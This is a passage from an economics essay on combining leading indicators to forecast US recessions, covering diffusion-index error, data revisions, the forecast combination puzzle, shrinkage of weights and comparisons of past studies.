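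A survey that asks only about direction works well for employment. Over the whole period, Waddell found a correlation of 0.68 between the Richmond Fed's survey index and a count built later from official employment records, and from mid-2002 the correlation was 0.77. The survey results come out within the month, while the official records take six months.

### The margin of error

Users often treat a diffusion index as exact, although it has a sampling error like any other survey figure. Let u be the share of respondents who report a rise, d the share who report a fall and n the number of respondents. Pinto, Sarte and Sharp show that the index u − d has a standard error of

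√{[(u + d) − (u − d)²] / n}

*Why Use a Diffusion Index?* (Pinto and Waddell, 2022) gives an example with 132 firms, of which 63 report more employees, 25 fewer and 44 no change. The index is 29 on a scale from −100 to 100. Its standard error is 6.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 to 42.

The index is zero if all 132 firms report no change, and also if half report a rise and half a fall. Its standard error is zero in the first case and 8.7 in the second.

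Small movements around zero deserve little attention. The Richmond Fed's *What do Diffusion Indices Tell Us?* (2019) says that its manufacturing indexes must be above 5 or below −5 to differ from zero with 68% confidence. At the usual 95%, they would have to be nearly 10 points from zero. The University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points. When the preliminary index slipped from 77.5 to 75.2 in October 2013, around the time of the government shutdown, the press reported that consumers had become less optimistic, although the drop was well within that margin.

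The sampling-error formula for a proportion is only a rough guide here because leading indicators are not a random sample, but it shows how imprecise a share based on few indicators can be. If five of ten independent indicators are rising, the 95% interval for the share is about ±31 points. With Stekler and Zhao's 166 series, the interval for one month's reading is about ±8 points, which is more than the 5-point gap between their two higher thresholds, which represent shares of 55% and 60%. The interval is narrower if the readings are smoothed and wider if the series overlap.

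The Chicago Fed publishes both a weighted average of 85 monthly indicators and a diffusion index. In June 2026 the three-month average of the weighted index rose slightly to −0.05, while the diffusion index fell slightly to −0.03, its lowest since February (Haver Analytics, 2026, *Chicago Fed National Activity Index Up in June but Still Negative*). The disagreement meant very little, since both were close to zero and the three-month average signals a recession only below −0.70.

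### Why revisions seldom flip a sign

Statistical agencies revise most series after first publishing them. Every revision changes an average of the indicators in proportion to its size, but it changes a count of rising indicators only if it turns a rise into a fall or the reverse. Suppose the revisions to a series have a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The chance that a revision turns a rise into a fall is about 2% if the first estimate was a rise of 0.6%, and 37% if it was a rise of 0.1%. Most reversals therefore happen in series that had hardly moved, and reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the count.

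This protection is much weaker when many series are revised in the same direction. A revision that lowers every industry's growth by the same amount lowers m, and the count falls just as it would if the economy had been weaker. Growth in many series is also close to zero near a turning point, so a small common revision can switch many of them between rising and falling.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment count had this problem in 2008. The table compares the figures the bureau published in spring 2009 (*Diffusion indexes of employment change*) with those published in January 2012.

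| Month | Spring 2009 figure | January 2012 figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | 42.1 | 52.8 |
| February 2008 | 40.6 | 48.7 |
| March 2008 | 44.1 | 50.6 |
| September 2008 | 34.7 | 29.3 |
| March 2009 | 22.0 | 15.8 |

Over the 15 months from January 2008, revisions averaged 4.3 points in absolute value. Part of this may come from changes to the list of industries, which shrank from 271 to 266. The revised count made the start of the recession look milder and its worst months look worse. The figure for January 2008, the first month after the peak, was revised from clearly below 50 to above it, so a rule that signalled a recession below 50 would have done so with the old figure but not with the new one. Stekler and Zhao's count also lost most of its early warning of this recession in real time.

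### Dating each series first, or combining first

Burns and Mitchell dated the peak and trough of each series and then looked for the months where these dates clustered. Today's NBER committee looks mainly at a few broad totals. Stock and Watson call the older approach "date then average" and the newer one "average then date". The older approach discards almost all information about how far each series rose or fell, because each series contributes only the month in which it turned.

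Taking the median of the series' peak dates can give a different result from averaging the series and then dating the peak of the average. Suppose two of three growing series peak in March and then fall by 0.1 a month, while the third keeps growing by 0.5 a month until June. The median peak date is in March, but the average of the three series rises by 0.1 a month from March to June, so it peaks in June.

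Stock and Watson tested both approaches on 270 monthly US series from 1959 to 2010, all components of industrial production, employment, sales or personal income. They dated the turning points in each series and each combined index with a standard algorithm that looks for peaks and troughs in smoothed data. The table shows how far, on average, the resulting dates were from the NBER's 16 turning points.

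| Method | Average error (months) |
|---|---|
| Combine first: equal-weighted index of four standardised totals | 0.69 |
| Combine first: Conference Board coincident index | 1.06 |
| Combine first: monthly GDP | 1.25 |
| Combine first: factor index | 1.40 |
| Date first: median date of the series | 0.88 |
| Date first: most common date | 1.12 |
| Date first: mean date | 1.34 |

The median date came within about a fifth of a month of the best combined index and did better than the other three. The GDP figure looks better than it should because monthly GDP showed no recession in 1980 or 2001, and the average leaves those episodes out. The benchmark also favours combining first, since the NBER's committee relies on the same four totals that make up the equal-weighted index. An earlier paper, Stock and Watson's *Indicators for Dating Business Cycles* (2010), also found that the approaches usually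 agreed to within a month. In most episodes the order of dating and combining seems to make little difference, which fits with Mathy and Zhao's finding that a count and a factor model turned at almost the same dates around 1929.

Dating each series first has the advantage of giving a margin of error. With 270 series, the standard error of a turning point was usually 0.5 to 0.8 months, so the 95% interval was about 1 to 1.5 months either way. Stock and Watson had no margin of error for the combined indexes.

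However, the test covers only the 12 months on either side of each known NBER date. It therefore shows how well the directions of many series can date a recession already known to have happened, but it can't measure false alarms. The algorithm also needs data from later months to recognise a peak, as Moore's historical index does.

The two approaches disagreed most when the series' turning points were spread over a long period. After the March 1991 trough, a group of mostly employment series did not recover until early 1992, which made the mean date about two months too late. The median and the most common date hardly moved because, like a count, they are little affected by an extreme reading.

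The individual indicators' peaks were spread over about a year around the NBER's date of December 2007. The most common date was June 2007, six months before the NBER's, and a slightly smaller cluster fell in February 2008, two months after it. The three combined indexes of current activity, which offset early declines in some indicators with continuing growth in others, all put the peak within a month of the NBER's date.

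## Whether weights can be estimated from so few recessions

Estimated weights would beat both a count and an equal-weighted average if a forecaster could measure the differences between indicators accurately. But these measurements always contain error, and the error is larger when there are fewer data. The United States had 12 recessions between 1948 and 2020, so the case for estimated weights depends on how much a forecaster can learn from about a dozen examples.

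### The forecast combination puzzle

In 1969 J. M. Bates and Clive Granger derived the best weights for combining two forecasts. Suppose that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average, and that their errors have variances v_1 and v_2 and covariance c. The combination with the smallest error variance gives the first forecast the weight

w = (v_2 − c)/(v_1 + v_2 − 2c)

and gives the rest to the second. A forecaster who knew these three quantities could never do worse with this combination than with the simple average. In practice she has to estimate them from past errors, and then the simple average often wins. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. It is as old as the method, since Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, trace the observation back to Bates and Granger's own paper.

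Stock and Watson (2003), in *How Did Leading Indicator Forecasts Perform During the 2001 Recession?*, forecast output growth for 1999 to 2002 separately from each of 37 leading indicators, then combined the forecasts. For GDP growth over four quarters, the simple average reduced the mean squared error by 6% relative to a benchmark that predicted growth from its own past. A weighted average that favoured the indicators with the best recent records reduced it by 2%. Over two quarters, the reductions were 5% and 3%.

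### What it costs to estimate one weight

Take two unbiased forecasts with uncorrelated errors, one with a variance of 1 and the other with a variance of 1.5. The formula gives the better forecast a weight of 0.6. The error variances of the two combinations are:

- Best weights: 0.6² × 1 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.600
- Equal weights: 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 1.5 = 0.625

Equal weights raise the error variance by only 0.025, about 4%, although one forecast is clearly better than the other. Missing the best weight by d adds 2.5 × d² to the variance, where 2.5 is the variance of the difference between the two errors. Small misses therefore add very little, and equal weights miss by only 0.1.

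An estimated weight also misses. The forecaster can estimate it by regressing the second forecast's error on the gap between the two errors. If she has T independent pairs of past errors, the variance of her estimate is roughly the leftover variance divided by T times the variance of the gap, or 0.6/(2.5T) = 0.24/T. Her expected loss is 2.5 times that, which is 0.6/T. Estimating the weight pays only if

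0.6/T < 0.025, so T > 24

With 24 observations, her estimate typically misses by 0.1, the same as equal weights. With 12 observations, her expected loss is 0.05, twice the loss from equal weights.

The break-even point is very sensitive to how much the forecasts differ:

| Error variance of the worse forecast (better = 1) | Weight on the better forecast | Variance with best weights | Variance with equal weights | Observations needed |
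|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.524 | 0.525 | 440 |
| 1.25 | 0.56 | 0.556 | 0.563 | 80 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 3 |

The calculation is a large-sample approximation, so the last two rows are somewhat optimistic. Supporters of the yield gap could still answer, based on these rows, that if one indicator is two or three times as accurate as another, even a dozen observations are enough to justify giving the more accurate one more weight.

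Two complications raise the number of observations needed. The first is that part of what happens to the economy can't be forecast, which adds the same error to every forecast. If this common error has a variance of 1, the best achievable variance rises from 0.6 to 1.6, while the gain from the best weights stays at 0.025. The forecaster then needs 64 observations, because the extra noise makes it harder to tell which forecast is better.

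The second is that she usually has more than two forecasts. According to Elliott and Liao, estimating weights for m forecasts from T observations raises the error variance by the best achievable variance times (m − 1)/T. Suppose she has ten forecasts with uncorrelated errors, five with a variance of 1 and five with a variance of 1.5. The variance with equal weights is again about 4% above the minimum, but she now has nine weights to estimate and needs 216 observations for the estimated weights to do as well as equal weights.

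### How many observations a dozen recessions provide

The NBER lists 12 recessions since 1948, the last of which ended in April 2020. Twelve is half the number of observations needed in the simplest example. A supporter of estimated weights could object that these recessions lasted more than 120 months in total, and the expansions between them several hundred.

Months within one recession are not independent, however. If each month's forecast error has a correlation of 0.9 with the previous month's, and errors in different recessions are unrelated, a ten-month recession provides about as much information as 1.4 independent months, and 12 such recessions provide about as much as 16. Expansions help to measure how often an indicator gives false alarms, but only recessions can be used to measure how often it gives a warning when one is needed.

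Twelve recessions are too few to estimate an indicator's hit rate precisely. Suppose one indicator warns of 80% of recessions and another 60%. If their successes are independent, the weaker indicator will match or exceed the stronger one's hit rate over 12 recessions about 19% of the time. The log-odds weight for yes-or-no signals, discussed earlier, depends on these hit rates, so a forecaster who estimated it from those 12 recessions would have about the same chance of failing to identify which indicator should get more weight.

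A forecaster can get more data by fitting the weights to economic growth in every month, but Hymans objected that ordinary months then dominate the weights. Fitting them to recessions instead uses the right target but leaves few observations. This shortage does not rule out estimated weights for every set of indicators, since Berge found that they forecast recessions better than equal weights did.

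### Testing the explanation

Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attributed the puzzle to this kind of estimation error, based on simulations and a reanalysis of Stock and Watson's 2001 results. If the best weight is one half, an estimated weight can only add noise. The effect is small, but the simple average still forecasts better because the possible gain from estimating the weight is even smaller. They also thought that the simple average's advantage in Stock and Watson's data was too small to matter in practice.

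They advise anyone who does estimate weights to ignore the covariance between the forecast errors and use only the variances. The covariance belongs in the formula, but estimating it can make the weights much less precise. Suppose a forecaster has 30 observations of two equally accurate forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. The standard deviation of the estimated weight is about 0.27 with the full formula and 0.05 without the covariance. Using the full formula, she could easily give one forecast 80% of the weight when the correct weight is 50%.

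*The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) works out the theory for any number of forecasts. It shows that estimating the weights adds variance, as in the example above, and can bias the combination even if every forecast in it is unbiased, because the same data often produce both the weights and the forecasts. In the paper's simulations, only the added variance was more than negligible.

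Claeskens and colleagues simulated a series in which each value depends on the previous two. They combined two forecasts, one based on the latest value and the other on the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated the experiment a million times for each setting. The table gives the error variance of the combined forecast in four of the settings.

| Worse forecast's error variance relative to the better one's | Equal weights | Estimated weight, ignoring covariance | Estimated weight, full formula |
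|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| 1.3 | 1.46 | 1.44 | 1.46 |
| 1.6 | 1.77 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 2.3 | 2.71 | 2.32 | 2.28 |

The full formula makes the combination 3% worse when the forecasts are equally good, but improves it by about 16% when one is much better. For the setting in the second row, the break-even calculation gives about 27 observations. This is consistent with the simulation, where equal weights and the full formula were almost exactly tied with 30 observations. Ignoring the covariance worked well throughout, which supports Smith and Wallis's advice.

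The puzzle exists only if real forecasts are nearly as good as one another. Elliott and Liao tested whether they are, using forecasts of US real GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019. For every pair of forecasters with at least 40 quarters in common, they estimated how far each one strayed from the best available forecast. All the pairs strayed in similar directions, and most of the forecasters had similar error variances. The simple average also beat estimated weights out of sample in about half of the 6,648 groups of three forecasters they formed.

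Equal weights can be the best possible even when some forecasts are more accurate than others. This happens exactly when each forecast's error variance plus its error covariances with all the others comes to the same total. For example, equal weights are best for three forecasts with error variances of 1, 1.2 and 1.4 if the covariance is 0.7 between the first and second, 0.5 between the first and third, and 0.3 between the second and third. The least accurate forecast gets a third of the weight because its errors covary less with the others'.

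Elliott and Liao then simulated forecasts with different patterns of overlap. The next table gives their mean squared errors for combinations of seven forecasts, with weights estimated from 100 observations. The "best subset" method tries every group of three or more forecasts and averages the group with the best past record. The last column gives the number of observations that estimated weights need to match the simple average, calculated from their formula for estimation error.

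| How the seven forecasts are related | Best weights, if known | Estimated weights | Simple average | Best subset | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two are independent, five are near-copies of one another | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.53 | 42 |
| Random positive overlap, no negative weights needed | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.46 | 370 |
| Random positive overlap, some ideal weights negative | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 50 |

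The simple average does best only in the middle row, so the case for equal weights depends on which row describes leading indicators. The first row supports Zarnowitz's warning about including several measures of nearly the same thing, but a forecaster can fix that by removing the near-copies, without estimating weights. The third row is a harder case for equal weights. Hymans found negative weights on building permits and the factory workweek, and if those were real, equal weights would waste useful information. But a forecaster would need about 50 independent observations to benefit from that information.

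These results come from simulations and from professional forecasters, who read the same news and often use similar models. Building permits and the yield gap have much less in common. The survey evidence therefore probably overstates how well equal weights suit a list of leading indicators, although it remains a good guide to averaging professional forecasts.

### Whether a test could tell the difference

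Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. Forecasters usually fit each model first and then estimate the weights. Frazier and colleagues prove that, after this two-step procedure, standard tests of forecast accuracy have very little power to distinguish one set of weights from another, because the noise in the underlying models is much larger than the effect of the weights.

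In a simulation with two forecasts, the best weight on the first was 0.25. Each run used half of the sample to estimate the weights and the other half to test whether they beat equal weights. In samples of fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time.

Their remedy is to estimate the models and the weights together, which removed the puzzle in their example of daily stock returns. A recession logit that includes all the indicators already does this. But it has far less data than a model of daily returns, and its weights must still be estimated from the same few recessions.

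Given this result, a study of recession forecasts that finds no significant difference between equal and estimated weights is weak evidence that they are equally good. A forecaster also cannot expect to show from her own records that her estimated weights are better. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), which extends the theory from single-number forecasts to whole probability distributions, treats equal performance as a plausible default when nobody can be sure which forecasts are better.

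### Shrinking the weights towards equality

A forecaster does not have to choose between the two extremes. She can start from equal weights and move only part of the way towards the estimate:

weight = 0.5 + k × (estimated weight − 0.5)

Setting k = 0 gives equal weights and k = 1 gives the full estimate. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, the expected loss is 2.5 × [(1 − k)² × 0.01 + k² × 0.24/T]. The first term is the loss from staying too close to equal weights, and the second is the loss from noise in the estimate. The total is smallest when k = T/(T + 24). The best k is therefore one half when T = 24, the number of observations at which equal weights and fully estimated weights have the same expected loss.

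| Observations | Best k | Equal weights | Fully estimated weight | Shrunken weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.625 | 0.650 | 0.617 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.613 |
| 48 | 0.67 | 0.625 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| 240 | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.603 | 0.602 |

The shrunken weight is best in every row, but this overstates how well the method would do in practice, because the best k depends on how far the ideal weight is from one half, which is what the forecaster is trying to find out. With 12 observations, even the ideal amount of shrinkage improves on equal weights by only about 1%.

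Statisticians have reached the same compromise in several ways. *A Bayesian Framework for Combining Valuation Estimates* (2007) describes a 1986 proposal by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, in which the forecaster starts with a prior belief in equal weights and updates it with the data. *Flexible global forecast combinations* (2022) describes a version that adds the same penalty, λ, to every forecast's error variance before calculating the weights. In the two-forecast example, the weight on the better forecast is (1.5 + λ)/(2.5 + 2λ). It falls from 0.60 with no penalty to 0.56 when λ is 1 and 0.52 when λ is 5, and approaches one half as the penalty grows.

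The difficult part is choosing the amount of shrinkage. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best weights on one stretch of data, then uses a later stretch to find the blend of those weights and equal weights with the smallest squared error. The paper tests this method on forecasts of US stock returns from 13 financial and economic series between 1996 and 2019. One month ahead, the method shrank the weights almost completely to equal weights. The blend beat the historical average return, while equal weights and fully estimated weights each did worse than that average. At 12 and 24 months, versions of the estimated weights did best.

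Stock returns are a poor proxy for recessions because there is a new return every month. Feng and colleagues also found that the gains were smaller when they extended the data to 2024. Still, the pattern fits the theory that shrinkage should be heaviest where the signal is weakest relative to the noise.

Shrinkage can also go wrong. In Elliott and Liao's simulations, it did almost exactly as well as the simple average when the average was good. With two independent forecasts and five near-copies, it stayed too close to equal weights, and its error was 1.69, compared with 1.60 for fully estimated weights.

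*The Simulacrum* (2026) avoids the shortage of data by training a neural network on artificial series, which can be generated in any number. Because the true behaviour of these series is known, the network can learn to estimate combination weights directly. The difficulty in applying this to recessions would be building artificial ones whose causes are as varied as those of real recessions.

### Auerbach's test of the official index

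The most direct test on leading indicators is Auerbach's *The Index of Leading Indicators* (1981). Auerbach studied the Commerce Department's index of 12 series when it still had explicit weights, which ranged from 0.930 for a measure of delivery times to 1.079 for share prices. He recalculated the index with equal weights, and its monthly changes had a correlation of 1.000 with the official ones. He concluded that the effort officials put into updating the weights had "no apparent purpose".

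He then asked whether a statistical method could find better weights. He predicted monthly changes in the unemployment rate and in industrial production from their own past and from ten past values of the index, using data from 1949 to 1977. The official index clearly helped to predict both. Next he estimated the 12 weights that gave the best fit. This reduced the sum of squared errors by 15% for unemployment, which was highly significant, and by 5% for industrial production, which was not significant.

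Auerbach scaled the estimated weights to average 1, like the official ones, and they looked odd. The layoff rate had a weight of 6.3 in the unemployment equation and 2.0 in the production equation. The weights on consumer-goods orders were 2.3 and −2.6, and those on building permits were −1.3 and 1.4. Auerbach thought negative signs were unsurprising because the 12 series were so highly correlated.

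They were also unstable. When he split the data in mid-1963 and fitted each half separately, he could reject the hypothesis that the equations with estimated weights were the same in both halves. He could not reject it for the equations that used the official index.

To test the equations on new data, Auerbach fitted them up to October 1973, just before the severe recession of 1973–75, and used them to forecast the period from November 1973 to October 1977. He allowed for publication delays by using only index values at least three months old. The table gives the root mean squared errors, including those for a cut-down index described below.

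| Forecast based on | Unemployment rate | Industrial production |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own past only | 0.0380 | 0.0136 |
| Official index | 0.0332 | 0.0101 |
| Index with estimated weights | 0.0357 | 0.0109 |
| Equal-weighted index of six selected series | 0.0386 | 0.0119 |

Errors were about 8% larger with estimated weights than with the official index for both targets. Estimated weights still beat having no index, but by only about half as much as the official index did for unemployment and three-quarters as much for production. The official index was better in all four years for unemployment and in three of the four for production. When Auerbach fitted the equations to only the ten years before the test, the index with estimated weights barely improved on having no index for unemployment (the error was 0.0389 in both cases).

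The last row shows the results of another common idea, dropping the weak series. Salih Neftci had found that only six of the 11 series he examined were individually useful for predicting these targets. Auerbach added up those six with equal weights, leaving out series such as share prices and building permits, and got worse forecasts than with all 12. For unemployment, the smaller index was worse than no index. Choosing series by their past record is a crude way of estimating weights, and it failed in the same way.

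This test deserves only limited confidence. It covers one recession. Its targets are unemployment and production in every month, so it does not measure whether either index would have warned of a recession. Most of the official index's advantage over no index came in the first two years, while the recession was under way, and for unemployment it did worse than no index in the last two years. The Commerce Department's advisers drew up their list using data to 1970 and published it in 1975, so they already knew how most of the indicators had behaved before the test began. Auerbach also compared equal weights with unrestrained estimates of 12 weights, and shrunken estimates might have done better than both.

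Auerbach's own interpretation was that the best mix of the 12 series changes over time, and that equal weights smooth out the changes. Under the estimation-error explanation, more data would solve the problem. But if the best weights keep changing, a longer history gives a forecaster a more precise estimate of an average that may not apply to the next recession.

### The recession index that missed 1990

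*A Procedure for Predicting Recessions with Leading Indicators* (1993) explains how Stock and Watson built the experimental index that Zarnowitz criticised. They fitted a statistical model that estimated the state of the economy from four series on current activity and forecast its path from seven leading indicators. To turn the forecast into a probability, they simulated at least 2,000 possible paths for the economy and classified a path as a recession if growth stayed below a threshold for six months in a row, or for seven months out of nine. The published index was the probability that the economy would be in recession six months later.

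The index fitted the past well. Between 1962 and 1988 it put the probability of a recession six months ahead below 25% in 251 months, and the economy was in recession six months later in only four of those cases. It put the probability at 75% or more in 32 months and was right in 25. But Stock and Watson had selected the seven indicators from a list of 55, which allows about 203 million combinations, using data from 1959 to 1988 that contained only five recessions. They acknowledged that picking a few series from so many increases the risk of overfitting.

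They began publishing the index every month in May 1989, so its forecasts from then on were a genuine out-of-sample test. Until September 1990, errors in the growth forecasts were only half as large as in the data used to fit the model. But the index did not predict the sharp contraction that began in October 1990.

Stock and Watson investigated the failure and attributed it to their choice of indicators, not to their definition of a recession or the mathematics of the model. The working-paper version, Stock and Watson (1992), explains that the index relied on financial variables and that this recession did not follow an especially tight monetary policy. Interest rates had predicted the recessions in the sample well partly because high rates had helped to cause them.

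Better weights estimated from past recessions would not have solved the problem, because a forecaster would have had no reason to favour the indicators that worked in 1990. Stock and Watson examined 45 indicators and found that almost all had failed that year. The few that gave a warning included building permits, consumer expectations, help-wanted advertising, oil prices and share prices, but these had given unclear signals before the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. Stock and Watson also checked whether series related to the 1990 downturn, such as consumer sentiment, would have improved the index on the data up to 1988, and none did so significantly.

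The episode does not clearly favor equal weights either. An average of 45 indicators, almost all of which missed the downturn, would have missed it too, and the official index gave no early warning. But the fitted index did concentrate the risk in one type of indicator, as Zarnowitz had complained.

Weights re-estimated after the 1990 recession would probably have favoured building permits and consumer expectations, which had both fallen sharply around that recession. But both stayed strong well into the 2001 recession. In Stock and Watson's comparison for 1999–2002, the squared error of forecasts of two-quarter GDP growth was 30% above the benchmark's when they were based on permits and 96% above it when they were based on consumer expectations. The yield gap, which had given no early signal in 1990, improved on the benchmark by 14%. Stock and Watson did not see how a forecaster in 1999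 could have known which of the many promising indicators to trust.

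## How the methods have compared in forecasting recessions

In Auerbach's test, nearly equal weights did better than fitted ones, and Stekler and Zhao's count was better at identifying recessions than at predicting them. Other tests cover more recessions and more ways of combining indicators, but their results seem at first to conflict. Equal weights come last in one large comparison and beat some fitted weights by a wide margin in another.

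Part of the reason is that most of the studies average the forecasts of several models, while a few count signals, and none compares a count, an equal-weighted index and estimated weights on the same series. The studies also differ in the quality of their indicators, how far ahead they forecast, how many recessions they cover and how they score the forecasts.

### Averaging 18 forecasts

Berge combined his 18 monthly indicators in four ways and forecast recessions up to 24 months ahead. His equal-weighted forecast is the average of the forecasts from 18 logit models with one indicator each. The other three methods are Bayesian model averaging, boosting with straight-line effects and boosting with curved effects. For the out-of-sample test, he fitted every model to the data up to May 1985, made the forecasts, then added a month of data and repeated the process. The test covers 338 months and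 three recessions. Each cell of the table gives the AUC on the data used to fit the models, then the AUC out of sample.

| Method | Current month | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead | 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.950 → 0.819 | 0.903 → 0.739 | 0.856 → 0.746 | 0.811 → 0.722 |
| Bayesian averaging | 0.983 → 0.928 | 0.925 → 0.871 | 0.890 → 0.879 | 0.844 → 0.812 |
| Boosting, straight lines | 0.982 → 0.965 | 0.931 → 0.908 | 0.900 → 0.868 | 0.845 → 0.808 |
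| Boosting, curves | 0.990 → 0.975 | 0.970 → 0.923 | 0.953 → 0.943 | 0.910 → 0.863 |

Equal weights rank last in every comparison, and their performance drops the most out of sample. The estimation-error argument implies the opposite, since fitted weights that had mostly captured chance patterns should have done worse on new data, with a larger drop than equal weights. Twelve months ahead, AUC fell by 0.011 for Bayesian averaging and by 0.110 for equal weights.

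The test gives fitted weights an advantage they would not have in real forecasting, because Berge added each month's recession status to the data immediately, although the NBER takes months to announce it.

His equal-weighted forecast is also not an equal-weighted index. He averages the models' log-odds and then converts the result to a probability. If model i has the constant a_i and the slope b_i, the average is

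(a_1 + … + a_N)/N + (b_1·x_1t + … + b_N·x_Nt)/N

When single-indicator forecasts are averaged, the weight on each indicator is its fitted slope divided by N, the number of indicators. If the indicators are standardised, one with a slope of 1.0 has ten times the influence of one with a slope of 0.1. These weights are estimated from past recessions, and the method omits only the adjustment for overlap between indicators. The results are therefore good evidence against averaging single-indicator forecasts, but only indirect evidence about an index like the Conference Board's, whose weights don't depend on recession dates.

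### Why averaged probabilities stay low

Berge's equal-weighted probability seldom moved far from the base rate, which is about 15% in his data. Weak models dilute the strong ones, but averaging also understates the evidence when every model is informative. Let e_i be the log evidence from model i, meaning the amount by which its log-odds exceed those of the base rate. If the indicators are conditionally independent, the evidence adds up:

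correct log-odds = base + (e_1 + … + e_N)

averaged log-odds = base + (e_1 + … + e_N)/N

Suppose four of the 18 models each put the probability of recession at 40%, while the other 14 contain no useful information and stay at 15%. If the four useful indicators are independent, the correct probability is 97%, but averaging the 18 models' log odds gives 19%. Dropping the 14 useless models raises the average only to 40%, because an average can't exceed its highest member. A forecaster who averages implicitly assumes that all her indicators repeat the same information, and 40% would be right if the four useful ones were copies of a single series.

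In the out-of-sample forecasts for the current month, the equal-weighted probability of recession peaked at 48% in October 2008, the tenth month of a severe recession. Bayesian averaging and both boosted models were close to 100% by then. With a base rate of 15%, a probability of 48% means that the average model had raised the log-odds by about 1.65. Eighteen independent indicators that each raised the log-odds by that much would have raised them by almost 30 in total. Even if overlap between the indicators had reduced that total by three quarters, the probability would have been above 99%.

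A forecaster can partly correct for this by lowering her threshold. For each method, Berge chose the threshold that maximised the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. These thresholds were 20% for equal weights and 51% for Bayesian averaging. A forecaster could also multiply the average evidence by a number between 1 and N, fitted to past recessions. This would require estimating one number instead of 18 and would correct the level of the probabilities without changing the ranking of months.

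Even with a lower threshold, the equal-weighted out-of-sample forecast did not signal a recession until September 2008, a year after the other three methods had indicated a high risk.

Dividing the evidence by N does not change the ranking of months, so it cannot by itself explain the low AUC. A drifting base rate may explain part of it. When the test began, 26% of the months in the data were recession months, because three recessions had fallen within the first ten years. By the end of 2007 the share was 13%. A forecast that stays near the base rate drifts down with it, so a quiet month in 1985 could get a higher probability than a recession month in 2001. The AUC compares months from the whole test period, so this drift lowers it, though much less for methods whose probabilities swing between 0 and 100%.

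### How the choice of score changes the ranking

The averaged forecast's relative performance depends on the measure used. On the data used to fit the models, it had an AUC of 0.950 for the current month, well above the 0.88 of the best single indicators. But its squared errors were significantly larger than those of the best single-indicator model, because it ranked the months well but gave them the wrong probabilities. Out of sample, its squared errors were significantly larger at all five horizons, although Berge's text describes its performance as about equal to that of the best single indicator.

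Mathy and Zhao's study of the Great Depression, which tests an actual count, has a similar conflict. They concluded from the dates of turning points that counting loses little information, but their AUC figures for 1929 to 1933 are less favourable to the count. The table gives the results for Moore's 21 series. For the forecasts one or more months ahead, they used data from 1925 to 1928 to estimate how far each series leads the economy.

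| Method | Current month, latest data | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Probit with a weight for each series | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Factor model | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

They repeated the exercise with more series and a longer training period, bringing the total to 33 comparisons, and the factor model had a higher AUC than the count in every one. "Little information loss" fairly describes the first column, where the gap is 0.03, but not the forecasts six months ahead, where it is 0.19.

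The two findings are compatible because a turning-point date and an AUC measure different things. Of the test's 60 months, 43 are in recession and only two are turning points, so the factor model could signal a false recovery in late 1931 and still get an excellent AUC. The dates matter more for predicting when a recession will start, but this test has only one peak, and two methods can easily agree on one date by luck.

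The count's weakness came partly from estimating a lag for each series, a step separate from weighting. Mathy and Zhao picked the lag at which each series had best separated recessions from expansions. For passenger-car production, the best lag was 12 months on data starting in 1919 and zero on data starting in 1925. The plain count, which uses the latest figure for every series, had an AUC of 0.95 for the current month. The AUC was 0.92 with lags estimated from the shorter period, which had one recession, and 0.69 with lags from the longer period, which had three. Estimating lags from a few recessions can hurt a count as much as estimating weights can hurt an index.

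### Good indicators, weak indicators and near-copies

In Mathy and Zhao's comparison, adding indicators improved the count, barely changed the factor model and worsened the probit. As their list grew from 21 series to 35 and then 42, the count's current-month AUC rose from 0.95 to 0.96 and then 0.98, the factor model's stayed between 0.98 and 0.99, and the probit's fell from 0.93 to 0.84 and then 0.73.

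The probit had to estimate up to 42 weights from little more than a decade of data, while the factor model used the recession dates to estimate only two, one for each factor.

The target the weights are fitted to matters as much as the number of weights. In *Model Averaging in Markov-Switching Models*, Guérin and Leiva-Leon (2015) compared weights fitted to economic growth with weights fitted to recession dates. A Markov-switching model assumes that growth alternates between a high and a low average rate, and estimates the probability that the economy is in the low-growth regime. They built 50 of these models for US growth, each using employment growth in a different US state as a predictor, and averaged the 50 recession probabilities.

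The out-of-sample test covers January 1979 to March 2014, including five recessions. The table gives the quadratic probability score (QPS) when national employment or industrial production is the measure of growth. The QPS is twice the average squared difference between the forecast probability of recession and the outcome, which is 1 in a recession month and 0 otherwise. Recessions made up 13.2% of the months in the test, and a constant forecast of 13.2% would score 0.229.

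| Weights on the 50 models | Employment, current month | Production, current month | Production, 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to past growth | 0.374 | 0.209 | 0.247 |
| Equal | 0.209 | 0.131 | 0.229 |
| Record on recessions, fixed | 0.196 | 0.148 | 0.231 |
| Record on recessions, updated monthly | 0.176 | 0.101 | 0.227 |
| One national model without state data | 0.210 | 0.102 | 0.231 |

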